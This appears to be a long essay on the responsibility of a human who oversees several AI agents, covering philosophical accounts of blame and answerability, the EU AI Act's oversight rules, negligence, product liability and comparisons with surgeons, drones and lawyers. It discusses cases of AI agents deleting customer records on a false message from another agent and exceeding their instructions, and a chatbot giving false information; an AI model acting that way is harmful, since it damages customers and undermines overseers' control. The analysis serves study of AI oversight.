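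Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works only if there was something wrong with that choice. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, the driver is not responsible for the crash, although he chose to drink the tea and to drive. An overseer who lets an untested agent delete accounts and then goes home is somewhat like the drunk driver, but one who starts ten well-tested agents because that is her job is not. Even the careless overseer is to blame only for one bad decision and its results, which is much less than everything her agents do.

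Tracing can also lead to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. He should check before the flight that the system will let him do what he ought to do, and if he could have but did not, he may be responsible for a later accident. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of this checking, and if they failed, responsibility goes back to them.

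In a well-known story, a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all the prisoners will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that the captain is responsible for the death because he created the choice. A manager who tells an employee to run ten agents or find another job has done nothing so terrible, but he has also decided what her options are.

### Meaningful human control

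Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but had no detailed account of what that required. Having a person present is not enough, since she might only press a button whenever a light comes on. To give the phrase a precise meaning, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

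To satisfy the tracking condition, a system must respond reliably to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it. It must be such that it would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. The program was tracking snow, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

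The records agent had much the same defect. It was tracking another agent's messages about closed accounts rather than whether the customers had closed them.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition without anyone watching it. A rule allowing each deletion only at the customer's own request would have been enough, even with the overseer asleep. So the argument against blaming her needs a qualification. An overseer with little control over single actions may still have a good deal of control over the kinds of things her agents do, provided that she writes their instructions and they follow them reliably.

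The tracing condition applies the reasoning about the drunk driver to everyone involved in designing or using a system. It requires at least one of them to understand what the system can do and to be a suitable person to hold responsible for it.

Neither condition for meaningful human control has to be met by the overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may respond to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers rather than those of its operator, and "at least one" person can mean several. An overseer who cannot change her agents' permissions might therefore work with a system that other people meaningfully control and she does not. Giving someone the title of overseer also does not create such control if nobody has it.

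### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for what the robots do. They suggest that a person of high enough rank volunteer beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. She would also get the praise if the robots did well. They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for his officers as part of the job even if nothing he did caused their conduct. If nobody volunteers, they write, the army should not use the robots.

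Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would give a sensible commander a strong reason to refuse unsafe machines, but only because the commander, whom they imagine as a president or a general, also decides whether to use them. The overseer of ten agents doesn't make that decision, and if she refuses to sign, the company can look for someone who will. By their reasoning, the executive who decides to run the agents should sign.

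In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that people cannot make themselves deserve blame by agreeing to it, because blame implies fault. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on whether she did something wrong, not on what she signed. The objection is convincing, and it applies to job descriptions as much as to military orders.

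Champagne and Tonkens could reply that signing makes the commander punishable without implying that she was at fault, just as some criminal laws already allow punishment without fault. Kiener answers that such laws usually deal with minor offences that carry little stigma, and place liability on those who gain most from a risky activity. A commander, however, could be punished for a war crime, and she is not the main beneficiary of the robots. It would be fairer to let her decide case by case whether to accept liability, but then she could refuse when nobody else was responsible.

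However, an agreement can create a duty to pay even without fault. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend cannot, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong. An overseer could similarly promise to pay for harm her agents cause. Whether it would be fair to enforce that promise depends partly on how freely she made it.

Champagne and Tonkens accept that a person forced to sign would not be liable, and that whoever forced her arguably would be. Employers rarely force anyone in the ordinary sense, but some employees have much more choice than others. An applicant who has other job offers, knows she will supervise ten agents and gets extra pay for the risk accepts the responsibility fairly freely. A customer service employee whose manager gives her two agents in January and eight more in June does not. She could resign, but that is a poor alternative if she needs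 the wages.

A supervisor who accepts responsibility for ten agents cannot know what she is accepting, because nobody knows what the agents will do over the next year. Kiener makes the same point about a commander, who chooses only once, when she takes the job, and cannot foresee the harm.

Champagne and Tonkens also suggest that soldiers who must use the robots could formally record that they are unwilling. An overseer can do something similar by warning her manager in writing that she cannot keep up. If he overrules her, their argument implies that she has not accepted responsibility for the consequences, and that he may have accepted it instead.

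### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener thinks people can accept a duty to answer for harm, and that some jobs can reasonably require them to do so, but he denies that they can accept blame in advance. He later argued that people often have the duty to answer for harm whether they accept it or not.

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* starts from a case made famous by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions.

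Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because, like strict liability, it does not depend on fault. But it lets a person escape blame by showing that he was careful, which strict liability does not. Sometimes it is enough for him to say that he did his best and could not have prevented what happened. Kiener presents this form of responsibility as the best explanation of what the driver owes the parents, without claiming to have proved that it exists. Kiener (2025) has since defended it at book length.

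In September 2026 he and three co-authors applied the idea to people who oversee AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She cannot approve every message without losing the benefit of the agent. So she writes down beforehand what the agent should achieve, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. Her duty as an overseer is to do this conscientiously, and when something goes wrong, people can ask her to defend how she did it.

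Suppose the agent declines several meetings in one week, each for a sensible reason, but most turn out to be with students who needed supervision. The students may demand an answer, and Baum and colleagues distinguish two good ones. The group leader could justify what happened by showing that her other commitments were more urgent, so that neither she nor the agent did anything wrong. Or she could offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have given students priority but showing that she could not reasonably have known this beforehand. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

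The overseer at the subscription company cannot justify the deletion, because the customers had never closed their accounts. But she may be able to justify her instructions, for example if she told the records agent to check every deletion and it failed to. In that case the developer has more to explain than she does. If her instructions did not mention messages from other agents, she needs an excuse, such as that nobody had told her that agents pass on one another's mistakes. She could also claim an exemption by replying that the company had never asked her to guard against what happened at night, which would place the harm outside her job.

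The customers would still be entitled to an answer even if nobody could reconstruct why the agents acted as they did. Baum and colleagues argue that this right comes from the interests the overseer was supposed to protect and does not depend on having a technical explanation.

### Two kinds of opportunity

David Shoemaker, another philosopher, denies that people can be answerable for harm they could not have foreseen. As Baum and colleagues explain his objection, a person is answerable only if she had access to the reasons against what she did. She needs the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so. The lorry driver had no such opportunity, because he could not have known that the child would be there. The sleeping overseer seems to be in the same position.

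Kiener's reply, which Baum and colleagues adopt, is that answerability does require an opportunity, but there are two kinds. One is the chance to notice a danger and respond to it at the time, which the overseer did not have. The other is the earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. People take precautions because of the reasons against the harm, so taking them is a way of responding to those reasons. The overseer could not have known that this message would be false, but she knew that deleting the wrong records would hurt customers, and she could have required approval for deletions. She therefore had the second kind of opportunity, and remains answerable even if she used it well.

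Shoemaker might respond that this makes her answerable for her precautions, but not for the deletion. In practice the difference is small, because the customers would ask her much the same questions either way. It could matter if her precautions were good. Explaining them would then be enough, unless she is also answerable for the deletion, in which case she may owe the customers an apology too.

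The step from duty to opportunity has a bigger problem, because an employer can write a duty into a job description without giving the employee any means of performing it. Baum and colleagues claim that anyone with a duty to guard against a harm also has a chance to take precautions against it. This is plausible for a driver, who can slow down or have a mechanic check the brakes. But if the company's engineers set the agents' permissions and the overseer could not change them, switch the agents off at night or get anyone to listen to her, she had no chance to take precautions. The reply to Shoemaker then does not show that she is answerable for the deletion, even if she agreed in her contract to be.

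Baum and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that an employer may limit what an overseer can put in her instructions, and that a system which demands so much from an unsupported person will fail in practice. However, their account presupposes adequate support, and they do not work out how much less responsibility an overseer bears without it. A reasonable extension would make her responsible for the precautions available to her, and make the people who ruled out other precautions responsible for those.

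### Several people who each owe a full answer

An overseer can be fully answerable without being the only person who is. Kiener describes a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car would not have crashed without both the software's mistake and the tyres' weaker grip. Because Carol and Dan each helped cause the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes, each must answer for all of it.

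Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the point that responsibility is not like a pie, where each extra person leaves less for the others. Someone who contributed only a little may have a weaker duty to answer, and it may make sense to question others first, but he still has to answer. (Compensation is more like a pie. If the customers lost $20,000 in credit, whatever the developer pays back is money that the company no longer owes them.)

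If this is right, accidents with AI usually leave too many people responsible, which Kiener admits is a problem in itself. Nobody can demand answers from every engineer, tester, regulator, manager and user, but picking out a few of them would be "arbitrary and unjust", he writes. This is a strong objection to making the overseer solely responsible, even though Kiener would normally count her among the responsible. He suggests that somebody could volunteer to answer, which would let others turn to that person without injustice. For the deleted records, the company is the natural volunteer, because it already has a contract with the customers and can get an explanation from the overseer, her manager and the developer more easily than the customers can.

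Baum and colleagues' account covers one person who supervises one or more agents, so it could apply to ten agents that each answered emails on their own. They leave for later work cases in which responsibility is spread across interactions among agents, several people share the oversight, or the overseer is an organisation. The deletion is a case of the first kind, because it began with a message from one agent to another. Their ideas are still useful for working out what to ask the overseer, but they do not settle who must answer for a failure that arises between agents.

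### Three versions of the ten-agent case

It makes a large difference how the overseer came to have ten agents.

| | She chose to run ten agents | Her employer gave her ten agents | She warned that ten was too many and her manager overruled her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame traced to an earlier choice | Hers, if she had reason to think ten was too many | Hers only for her own decisions, such as careless instructions | Mainly the manager's |
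| Responsibility accepted in advance | Fairly convincing, if she understood the risk | Doubtful, if she had little choice | She did not accept it |
| Strict moral answerability | For the harm, including the decision to run ten | For the precautions she could have taken | For the same precautions, while the manager answers for the number |

Suppose a company lets overseers run as many agents as they like and pays a bonus for each request the agents complete. One overseer starts with four agents and goes up to ten to earn more. She clearly could have avoided the risk but took it for her own gain, so she bears much of the responsibility and may well deserve blame. But she is not solely responsible, because someone at the company designed a bonus that rewarded her for adding agents and set no limit on how many she could add.

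When the employer decides how many agents a supervisor oversees, she is mostly responsible for how she supervised the ones she was given. She may also have had a duty to speak up. If she realised in March that she was approving requests without reading them and told nobody until the accident in September, she deserves some blame, though less if her manager habitually punished people who complained.

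An overseer who did warn her manager has a good excuse for failing to watch all ten agents, but she still had to use her limited time sensibly, for example by checking deletions before replies about opening hours. A warning may not be enough if the danger is serious. Someone whose agents adjust doses of medicine in a hospital should probably refuse to continue if she knows she cannot supervise them, even if refusing would harm her own interests. It would be unreasonable to expect that of an employee whose agents handle subscription refunds.

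### Testing coherence and fairness separately

Making one person solely responsible is coherent for some purposes. A company can give a single employee the task of reading the activity log, and a law can make a single party pay for all the damage. A company can also name one person to answer customers' questions, although other people will still owe those customers an answer. But no rule can make one person the only one who deserves blame. If the overseer's manager was also careless, the manager deserves some of the blame, whatever the overseer's contract says.

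A coherent rule about who pays can still be unfair. One test of fairness is who benefits from the risk, and Kiener uses the same test to argue against making commanders strictly liable. Suppose an overseer earns $60,000 a year and the company saves another $60,000 a year by not hiring a second. She does a harder job for the same salary. It is difficult to see why she should bear the losses if the company keeps the savings.

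It also matters who could have avoided the harm, and this test is less favourable to the overseer. She may have been able to spend a few minutes setting up an approval requirement for deletions, without burdening anyone. If so, it is fair to criticise her if she did not. But the company could have kept backups or hired someone for the night, and the developer could have made the agent check what other agents told it. The test therefore supports holding all three responsible, each for their own omissions.

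Finally, some parties can bear a loss much more easily than others. If the accident cost $150,000, a company with 50,000 subscribers could recover the money by charging each of them $3 more, or could have insured against it. The overseer would owe two and a half years' salary. This is a good reason not to make her pay for all of it, even if she was at fault.

These tests do not always favour the overseer. A freelance bookkeeper who runs ten agents for her own clients decides how many to use, keeps the fees and can buy insurance. Holding her responsible for whatever the agents do is about as fair as holding any small business owner responsible for her staff. The founder of PocketOS was in a similar position. The bookkeeper would also be liable under the limit that Pennsylvania's highest court set in *Yorston*, which requires the work to be the supervisor's own business or for his benefit.

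Customers who have lost money should not have to work out which of several strangers caused it, and supporters of sole responsibility could say that it at least gives them one clear person to turn to. But the company can fill that role, and it is easier for a customer to find than an employee whose name they have never heard.

It is usually fair to ask the overseer for an explanation, even when it would be unfair to make her pay. She was closer to the agents than anyone else, and giving an honest account is a much smaller burden than paying $150,000. However, the distinction between explaining and taking the blame is harder to maintain in a workplace than in philosophy. An overseer answers to people who can dismiss her and who may have their own reasons for wanting the accident to be her fault. The anaesthetist in the English case could explain himself to judges who had no stake in the result,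 whereas the overseer will probably have to explain herself first to the manager who gave her ten agents.

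## What the law now asks of a human overseer of AI

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules so far on people who oversee AI. It places duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI systems, but none on the employee who oversees them. The oversight duties do not apply yet and would probably not cover ten agents that issue refunds and edit accounts. An accident like the deleted records therefore falls mainly under older law on negligence, employment and defective products.

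### What the developer must build

The Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets out the duties of the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The version amended in July 2026, printed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

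- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The developer can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or both. Mishcon de Reya note that a recital to the Act, one of the explanatory notes that guide its interpretation, also calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override. The subscription company's customers needed such a limit at two in the morning, because nobody was there to press a stop button.

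Stopping an agent may also come too late. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has specified its trigger in advance, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. If an agent halts after deleting half the accounts, the company can restore them only if it has backups.

The duty concerning automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the reviewer sees 20 or 400 requests a day.

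Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the necessary oversight depends on the risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and somebody must be able to intervene in time.

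*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a human overseer, in the Act's sense, must be prepared and positioned to notice problems and step in, and that someone who clicks "approve" without judgement does not qualify. Baum and colleagues think a person who writes careful instructions beforehand and inspects the results can meet the standard. If so, an employer could comply by giving its overseer fewer decisions and more time for each.

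### Whom the deployer must choose

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Suppose the overseer worked for a recruitment company instead, and her ten agents ranked job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Competence and training would mean understanding how the rankings could go wrong, for example if the agents marked down applicants who had taken time off to raise children. Authority would mean being able to reject a ranking or halt the agents without asking a manager who wanted the vacancies filled by Friday.

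The Act does not define "support", but the term presumably includes enough time. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee, whereas Medicare's payment rules set such a limit for anaesthesia. An overseer who thought ten agents were too many would have to rely on general terms such as "support".

The deployer has other duties that would help the overseer. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Those logs may be the overseer's best evidence that she acted carefully, but a lawsuit can easily begin more than six months after an accident.

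Gardhouse and her co-authors see a large gap between the two articles. They read them as requiring the developer to specify oversight measures but not requiring the deployer to implement them, because the deployer's duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight. This reading may be too pessimistic, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the developer's measures, which seems to presuppose that they will implement them. But Gardhouse and her colleagues are right that the text should have been explicit about this.

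Article 14 may be harder to enforce than to interpret. An inspector can check that the company named an overseer and sent her on a course. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for what the article requires, which is that a person can actually override the system. To check that, the inspector would have to watch the overseer at work or test whether she catches errors.

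### When the rules start, and which agents they cover

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a week beforehand. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the postponement largely to delays in writing the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance.

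Even then, many agents will fall outside the oversight rules. Nannini and colleagues examine customer service agents that process refunds and change orders, much like those at the subscription company. These agents must meet transparency and data protection rules, but they are high-risk only if they feed into something like a credit or insurance decision. It is also hard to tell which systems are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

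### Does the Act make the overseer personally liable?

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act belong to the developer and the deployer. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). An employee normally uses the system under her employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer. A self-employed recruiter who ran ten agents for her own clients would be a deployer herself, and would have to make sure she was competent to oversee them.

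Assigning an employee to oversee AI agents does not transfer the company's own duties to her, though her employer can still discipline her, and someone harmed by her carelessness can sue her under national law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a person who reviewed 300 of an agent's proposals a day and approved harmful ones. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she would have had 96 seconds for each. The book argues that oversight is only a safeguard the company must provide, and that the company remains accountable under data protection law. It treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and describes her as a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over.

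That conclusion is persuasive at 300 proposals a day but would be less so at ten. The book acknowledges that this is a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the party that runs an agent and the person who reviews it.

### A duty nobody can perform

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, thinks that organisations expect too much of overseers. The university's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her argument that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without having the time or understanding to influence them, which sets them up to fail. Nannini and colleagues report her warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. Fink also worries that organisations will relax their other safeguards once a person is overseeing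 the AI.

Fink still sees a use for human overseers. People are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can give the affected person a hearing. A tax official who is bad at verifying 400 risk scores may still be good at listening to a taxpayer who can explain an odd payment. She therefore wants organisations to decide what the human overseer is for before appointing one.

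Htin makes a harsher criticism in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest. He writes that regulators who mandate a task humans cannot reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". His clearest example is a hospital that uses AI to detect tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye and then asks a doctor to verify the result, which she cannot do however hard she tries.

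Htin's argument is only partly right as a criticism of the AI Act. If effective oversight is impossible, the developer or the deployer is in breach, not the doctor, and the hospital can respond by changing how it uses the system. A company whose overseer cannot keep up with ten agents can give her four. Negligence law also requires reasonable care, which does not normally include doing the impossible. The argument is much stronger against an employer that makes its overseer guarantee every result. Htin is also right that a court looking back at an accident may too easily conclude that the person in charge should have noticed.

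### Was the overseer negligent?

Customers who sued over the deleted records could argue that the overseer should have required approval for mass deletions. Htin analyses such claims with a formula from Learned Hand, the American judge who also decided the 1932 case about tugboats without radios. Someone is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

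Suppose the accident cost $150,000 and had a 2% chance of happening in any year, making the expected loss $3,000 a year. If an approval step would have prevented the accident and taken $500 worth of the overseer's time each year, leaving it out was negligent, provided she had the power to add it. A second overseer at $60,000 a year would have cost twenty times the expected loss, so judged by this accident alone, the company was not negligent not to hire one.

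Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and the numbers here are invented. But the example shows that a court may find the overseer negligent for a missing setting while excusing the company for overloading her. The company's case is weaker if the court counts all the mistakes a second overseer would have caught, not only the one that led to the lawsuit.

If the overseer was negligent, her employer is vicariously liable, and customers will usually prefer to collect from the company. The company or its insurer may then be able to recover the money from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver had reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurer paid the father, and the House of Lords allowed it to recover the money from the son. British insurers later agreed among themselves, without any change in the law, not to bring such claims except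 in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

German labour courts protect employees more directly. An employee who causes a loss owes her employer nothing if she was only slightly careless, a share of the loss if she was ordinarily careless, and normally most or all of it if she was grossly careless. The courts also consider her pay and how dangerous the work was. This seems a sensible way to treat an overseer, since it gives her some reason to be careful without bankrupting her for one missed message.

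### Was the company negligent?

Customers can hold a company liable for its own carelessness without identifying a careless employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

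A company's defence may also fail if it argues that nobody could have predicted what its agents would do. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a defendant only has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. They add that deployers ought to know about such harm because there are published accidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. After the deletion at PocketOS became public, a company that lets agents delete records would struggle to argue that it could not have expected them to delete the wrong ones.

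Herbosch would judge deployers by the care they took rather than hold them strictly liable. He thinks the required care should rise with what the deployer knows about the agent. If the developer had warned the subscription company that its agents tend to believe one another's messages, the company would have had to do more to check those messages. If managers received that warning but never passed it on to the overseer, the stricter standard should apply to the company and not to her. Herbosch thinks this duty could come close to strict liability in simple cases where the deployer has all the relevant information.

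Groups of agents complicate the claim. According to Gabison and Xian, the original choice of an agent can be negligent selection. When that agent then hands parts of the job to other agents, they think a court would more likely treat its choices as a question of negligent supervision. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the law should go further and make whoever deploys a swarm of agents strictly liable. They warn that companies may be unable to insure against such liability without better ways of tracing and limiting what agents do.

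Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, so an overseer could not use that defence either. But AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not have been liable before. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. An overseer can still argue, for example, that the manager who gave her ten agents was at fault.

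### Was the agent defective?

In the European Union, the developer may be liable under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and so holds its maker strictly liable for defects. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

Proving a defect in an AI agent could still be very difficult, so the directive lets courts order developers to disclose evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the developer can rebut the presumption. The European Commission planned a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in February 2025, so national rules still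 govern negligence.

The revised directive would probably not help the subscription company's customers much. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. Customers could have had a claim if the agents had erased their family photographs. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as the lost account credit, and the account records were part of the company's own business. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the company would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

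### Driverless cars and drones

Some laws already deal with one person who supervises several machines. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human technical supervisor can switch each vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from a distance.

If a driverless bus meets a broken-down lorry and can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the bus must not decide to do so by itself. It must stop somewhere safe, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the information needed to decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must also respond when a vehicle reports a fault, switch the vehicle off when necessary, and contact the passengers if it has stopped. Nobody has to watch the road between signals from the vehicle.

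The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, pays for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, up to a limit. A careless technical supervisor can be liable under ordinary negligence law, but the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too. The keeper is also legally required to make sure the supervisor's tasks get done.

Germany's Road Traffic Act does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. This omission matters less than it would for AI agents, because a vehicle that needs help has to stop and wait. The agent that deleted the customers' records did not detect that it needed help, so a German-style duty to answer signals would not have alerted the overseer. Rules like Germany's can work for agents only if the agents reliably stop before doing anything serious that nobody has approved.

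American drone law has traditionally relied on one responsible pilot. The usual rules for small commercial drones make the remote pilot directly responsible for the flight and, without a waiver, let a pilot fly only one drone at a time. This is coherent because the person responsible for the drone is also flying it.

In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a different arrangement, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The company would hold the permit or certificate and be responsible for safe operation. It would appoint an operations supervisor to take charge of the whole operation, and flight coordinators to monitor the largely automated flights and intervene if necessary. There would be no pilot in the usual sense. A company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones.

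The proposal covered whom the regulator could hold to account, and left compensation for a person hit by a falling parcel mostly to state negligence law. The regulator had long held the pilot responsible for the aircraft, but it proposed to hold the company responsible once automation had taken over most of the flying. The supervisor and coordinators would have duties of their own, but these would not replace the company's responsibility.

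### Lawyers who sign for AI

Lawyers appear to be a counterexample, because courts do hold individual lawyers responsible for what AI writes. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer suing the airline Avianca for a client, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions that ended up in a filing. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the decisions it cited. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He wrote that using AI for help was not inherently improper. The lawyers made matters worse by standing by the invented cases after the other side and the court had questioned them.

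The basis for such fines is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a document certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis, even if another person or software wrote it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used the AI tool $3,000, and two colleagues whose signatures were on the filing $1,000 each because they had not checked it.

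This rule is strict but fair, because signing lawyers have control over what is filed and enough time to check it, which the overseer of ten agents lacks. Nothing reaches the court until they sign. Checking whether nine cases exist takes a few minutes, and reading them takes perhaps an afternoon. A lawyer who has not had time to check can usually ask for an extension or cut the doubtful citations. If a firm gave one lawyer 300 AI-written briefs a day to sign, the signature would mean no more than the approvals of the reviewer with 96 seconds per proposal, although the lawyer could still refuse to sign.

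Even here, a court that sanctions a lawyer under Rule 11 must hold the firm jointly responsible, unless there are exceptional circumstances. A firm therefore cannot normally avoid a fine by blaming the employee who signed.

Partners who supervise other lawyers have a more limited responsibility than lawyers who sign court filings. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. A similar duty covers assistants who are not lawyers, and the association's July 2024 guidance applies the same principles to AI tools. A partner is responsible for another lawyer's misconduct only if the partner ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A partner in charge of ten junior lawyers therefore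 does not break these rules merely because one of them cites an invented case in a filing.

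## What the operating-room history implies for the design of AI oversight

The surgeons' cases are useful for designing AI oversight only if an overseer is like a surgeon and her agents are like nurses. The overseer is much like a surgeon, but AI agents differ from nurses in ways that change some of the lessons.

### How far the comparison holds

Everyone in the operating room had to obey the surgeon, but he could not watch them all while he operated. The hospital chose the nurses, trained them, and wrote the procedure for counting sponges. A supervisor of ten AI agents can likewise give orders to any of them but can review only a fraction of what they do. Her employer chose the AI system, decided which records it could change, and set the number of agents.

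The differences between the two jobs mostly weaken the case for holding the overseer liable. The surgeon collected a fee and was often chosen by name, whereas the overseer earns a salary and is unknown to the customers. The surgeon could also operate elsewhere if a hospital gave him poor nurses. If the captain-of-the-ship rule was unfair to surgeons, it would be even less fair to the overseer.

A nurse has a licence and legal duties of her own. In *Lewis*, Wilcox noted that both Wisconsin's administrative code and the hospital's policy made the circulating nurse responsible for ensuring the count was done. When the court excused the surgeon, two other people had still broken a duty, and their employer was liable for them. An AI agent has no licence, assets or legal duties. If courts excused the overseer and changed nothing else, customers might find that nobody had been negligent. Abandoning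 the captain rule worked in surgery because hospitals were already liable for their nurses, and AI agents need some substitute for that liability.

Copies of one AI model can also fail together. Suppose two nurses each miss a lost sponge 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss it only 1% of the time. Two agents with the same miss rate that use the same model may misread the same message for the same reason, so both could miss a problem almost 10% of the time. Nurses are not fully independent either, and the two in *Lewis* were still wrong after four counts, but nurses differ from each other more than copies of a model do. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy, which is a good reason to keep the developer among the responsible parties.

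Finally, companies can record and restrict agents far more completely than hospitals can record and restrict nurses. Joseph Ybarra never learned who had hurt his shoulder, but a company can log every message its agents send and every action they take. It can also make some mistakes impossible by denying agents permission to delete records. A company that does neither is harder to excuse because both options were available to it.

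### Tie liability to control over the specific act

Under the borrowed-servant rule, responsibility for a harm depended on who controlled the particular act that caused it. Pennsylvania's courts erred when they treated a surgeon's general authority as control over a student's notes or over a needle in another room.

In the case of the deleted records, the overseer should be responsible for any careless gap in her instructions, but not for the agents' permissions if an engineer set them, or for the number of agents if a manager chose it.

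The law professor Frank Pasquale makes a similar distinction for medicine in Brookings' *When medical robots fail*. If prescribing software gives a doctor a wrong warning about two drugs, he thinks the patient should be able to sue both the doctor and the vendor. If the software makes the decision itself and the doctor cannot override it, he would excuse the doctor and hold the vendor strictly liable. An overseer who cannot change her agents' permissions is like the doctor who cannot override the software.

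The hard part is deciding what counts as control. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, describes how American courts decided whether oil companies were liable for the people who ran their petrol stations. The judges looked at who set prices and opening hours, and even at contract clauses about clean toilets, which had little to do with preventing accidents. Sykes warns that if courts look at how much control the contract gives a company, the company can escape liability by signing a contract that gives it none. He thinks courts should ask whether the company could have influenced how carefully the work was done.

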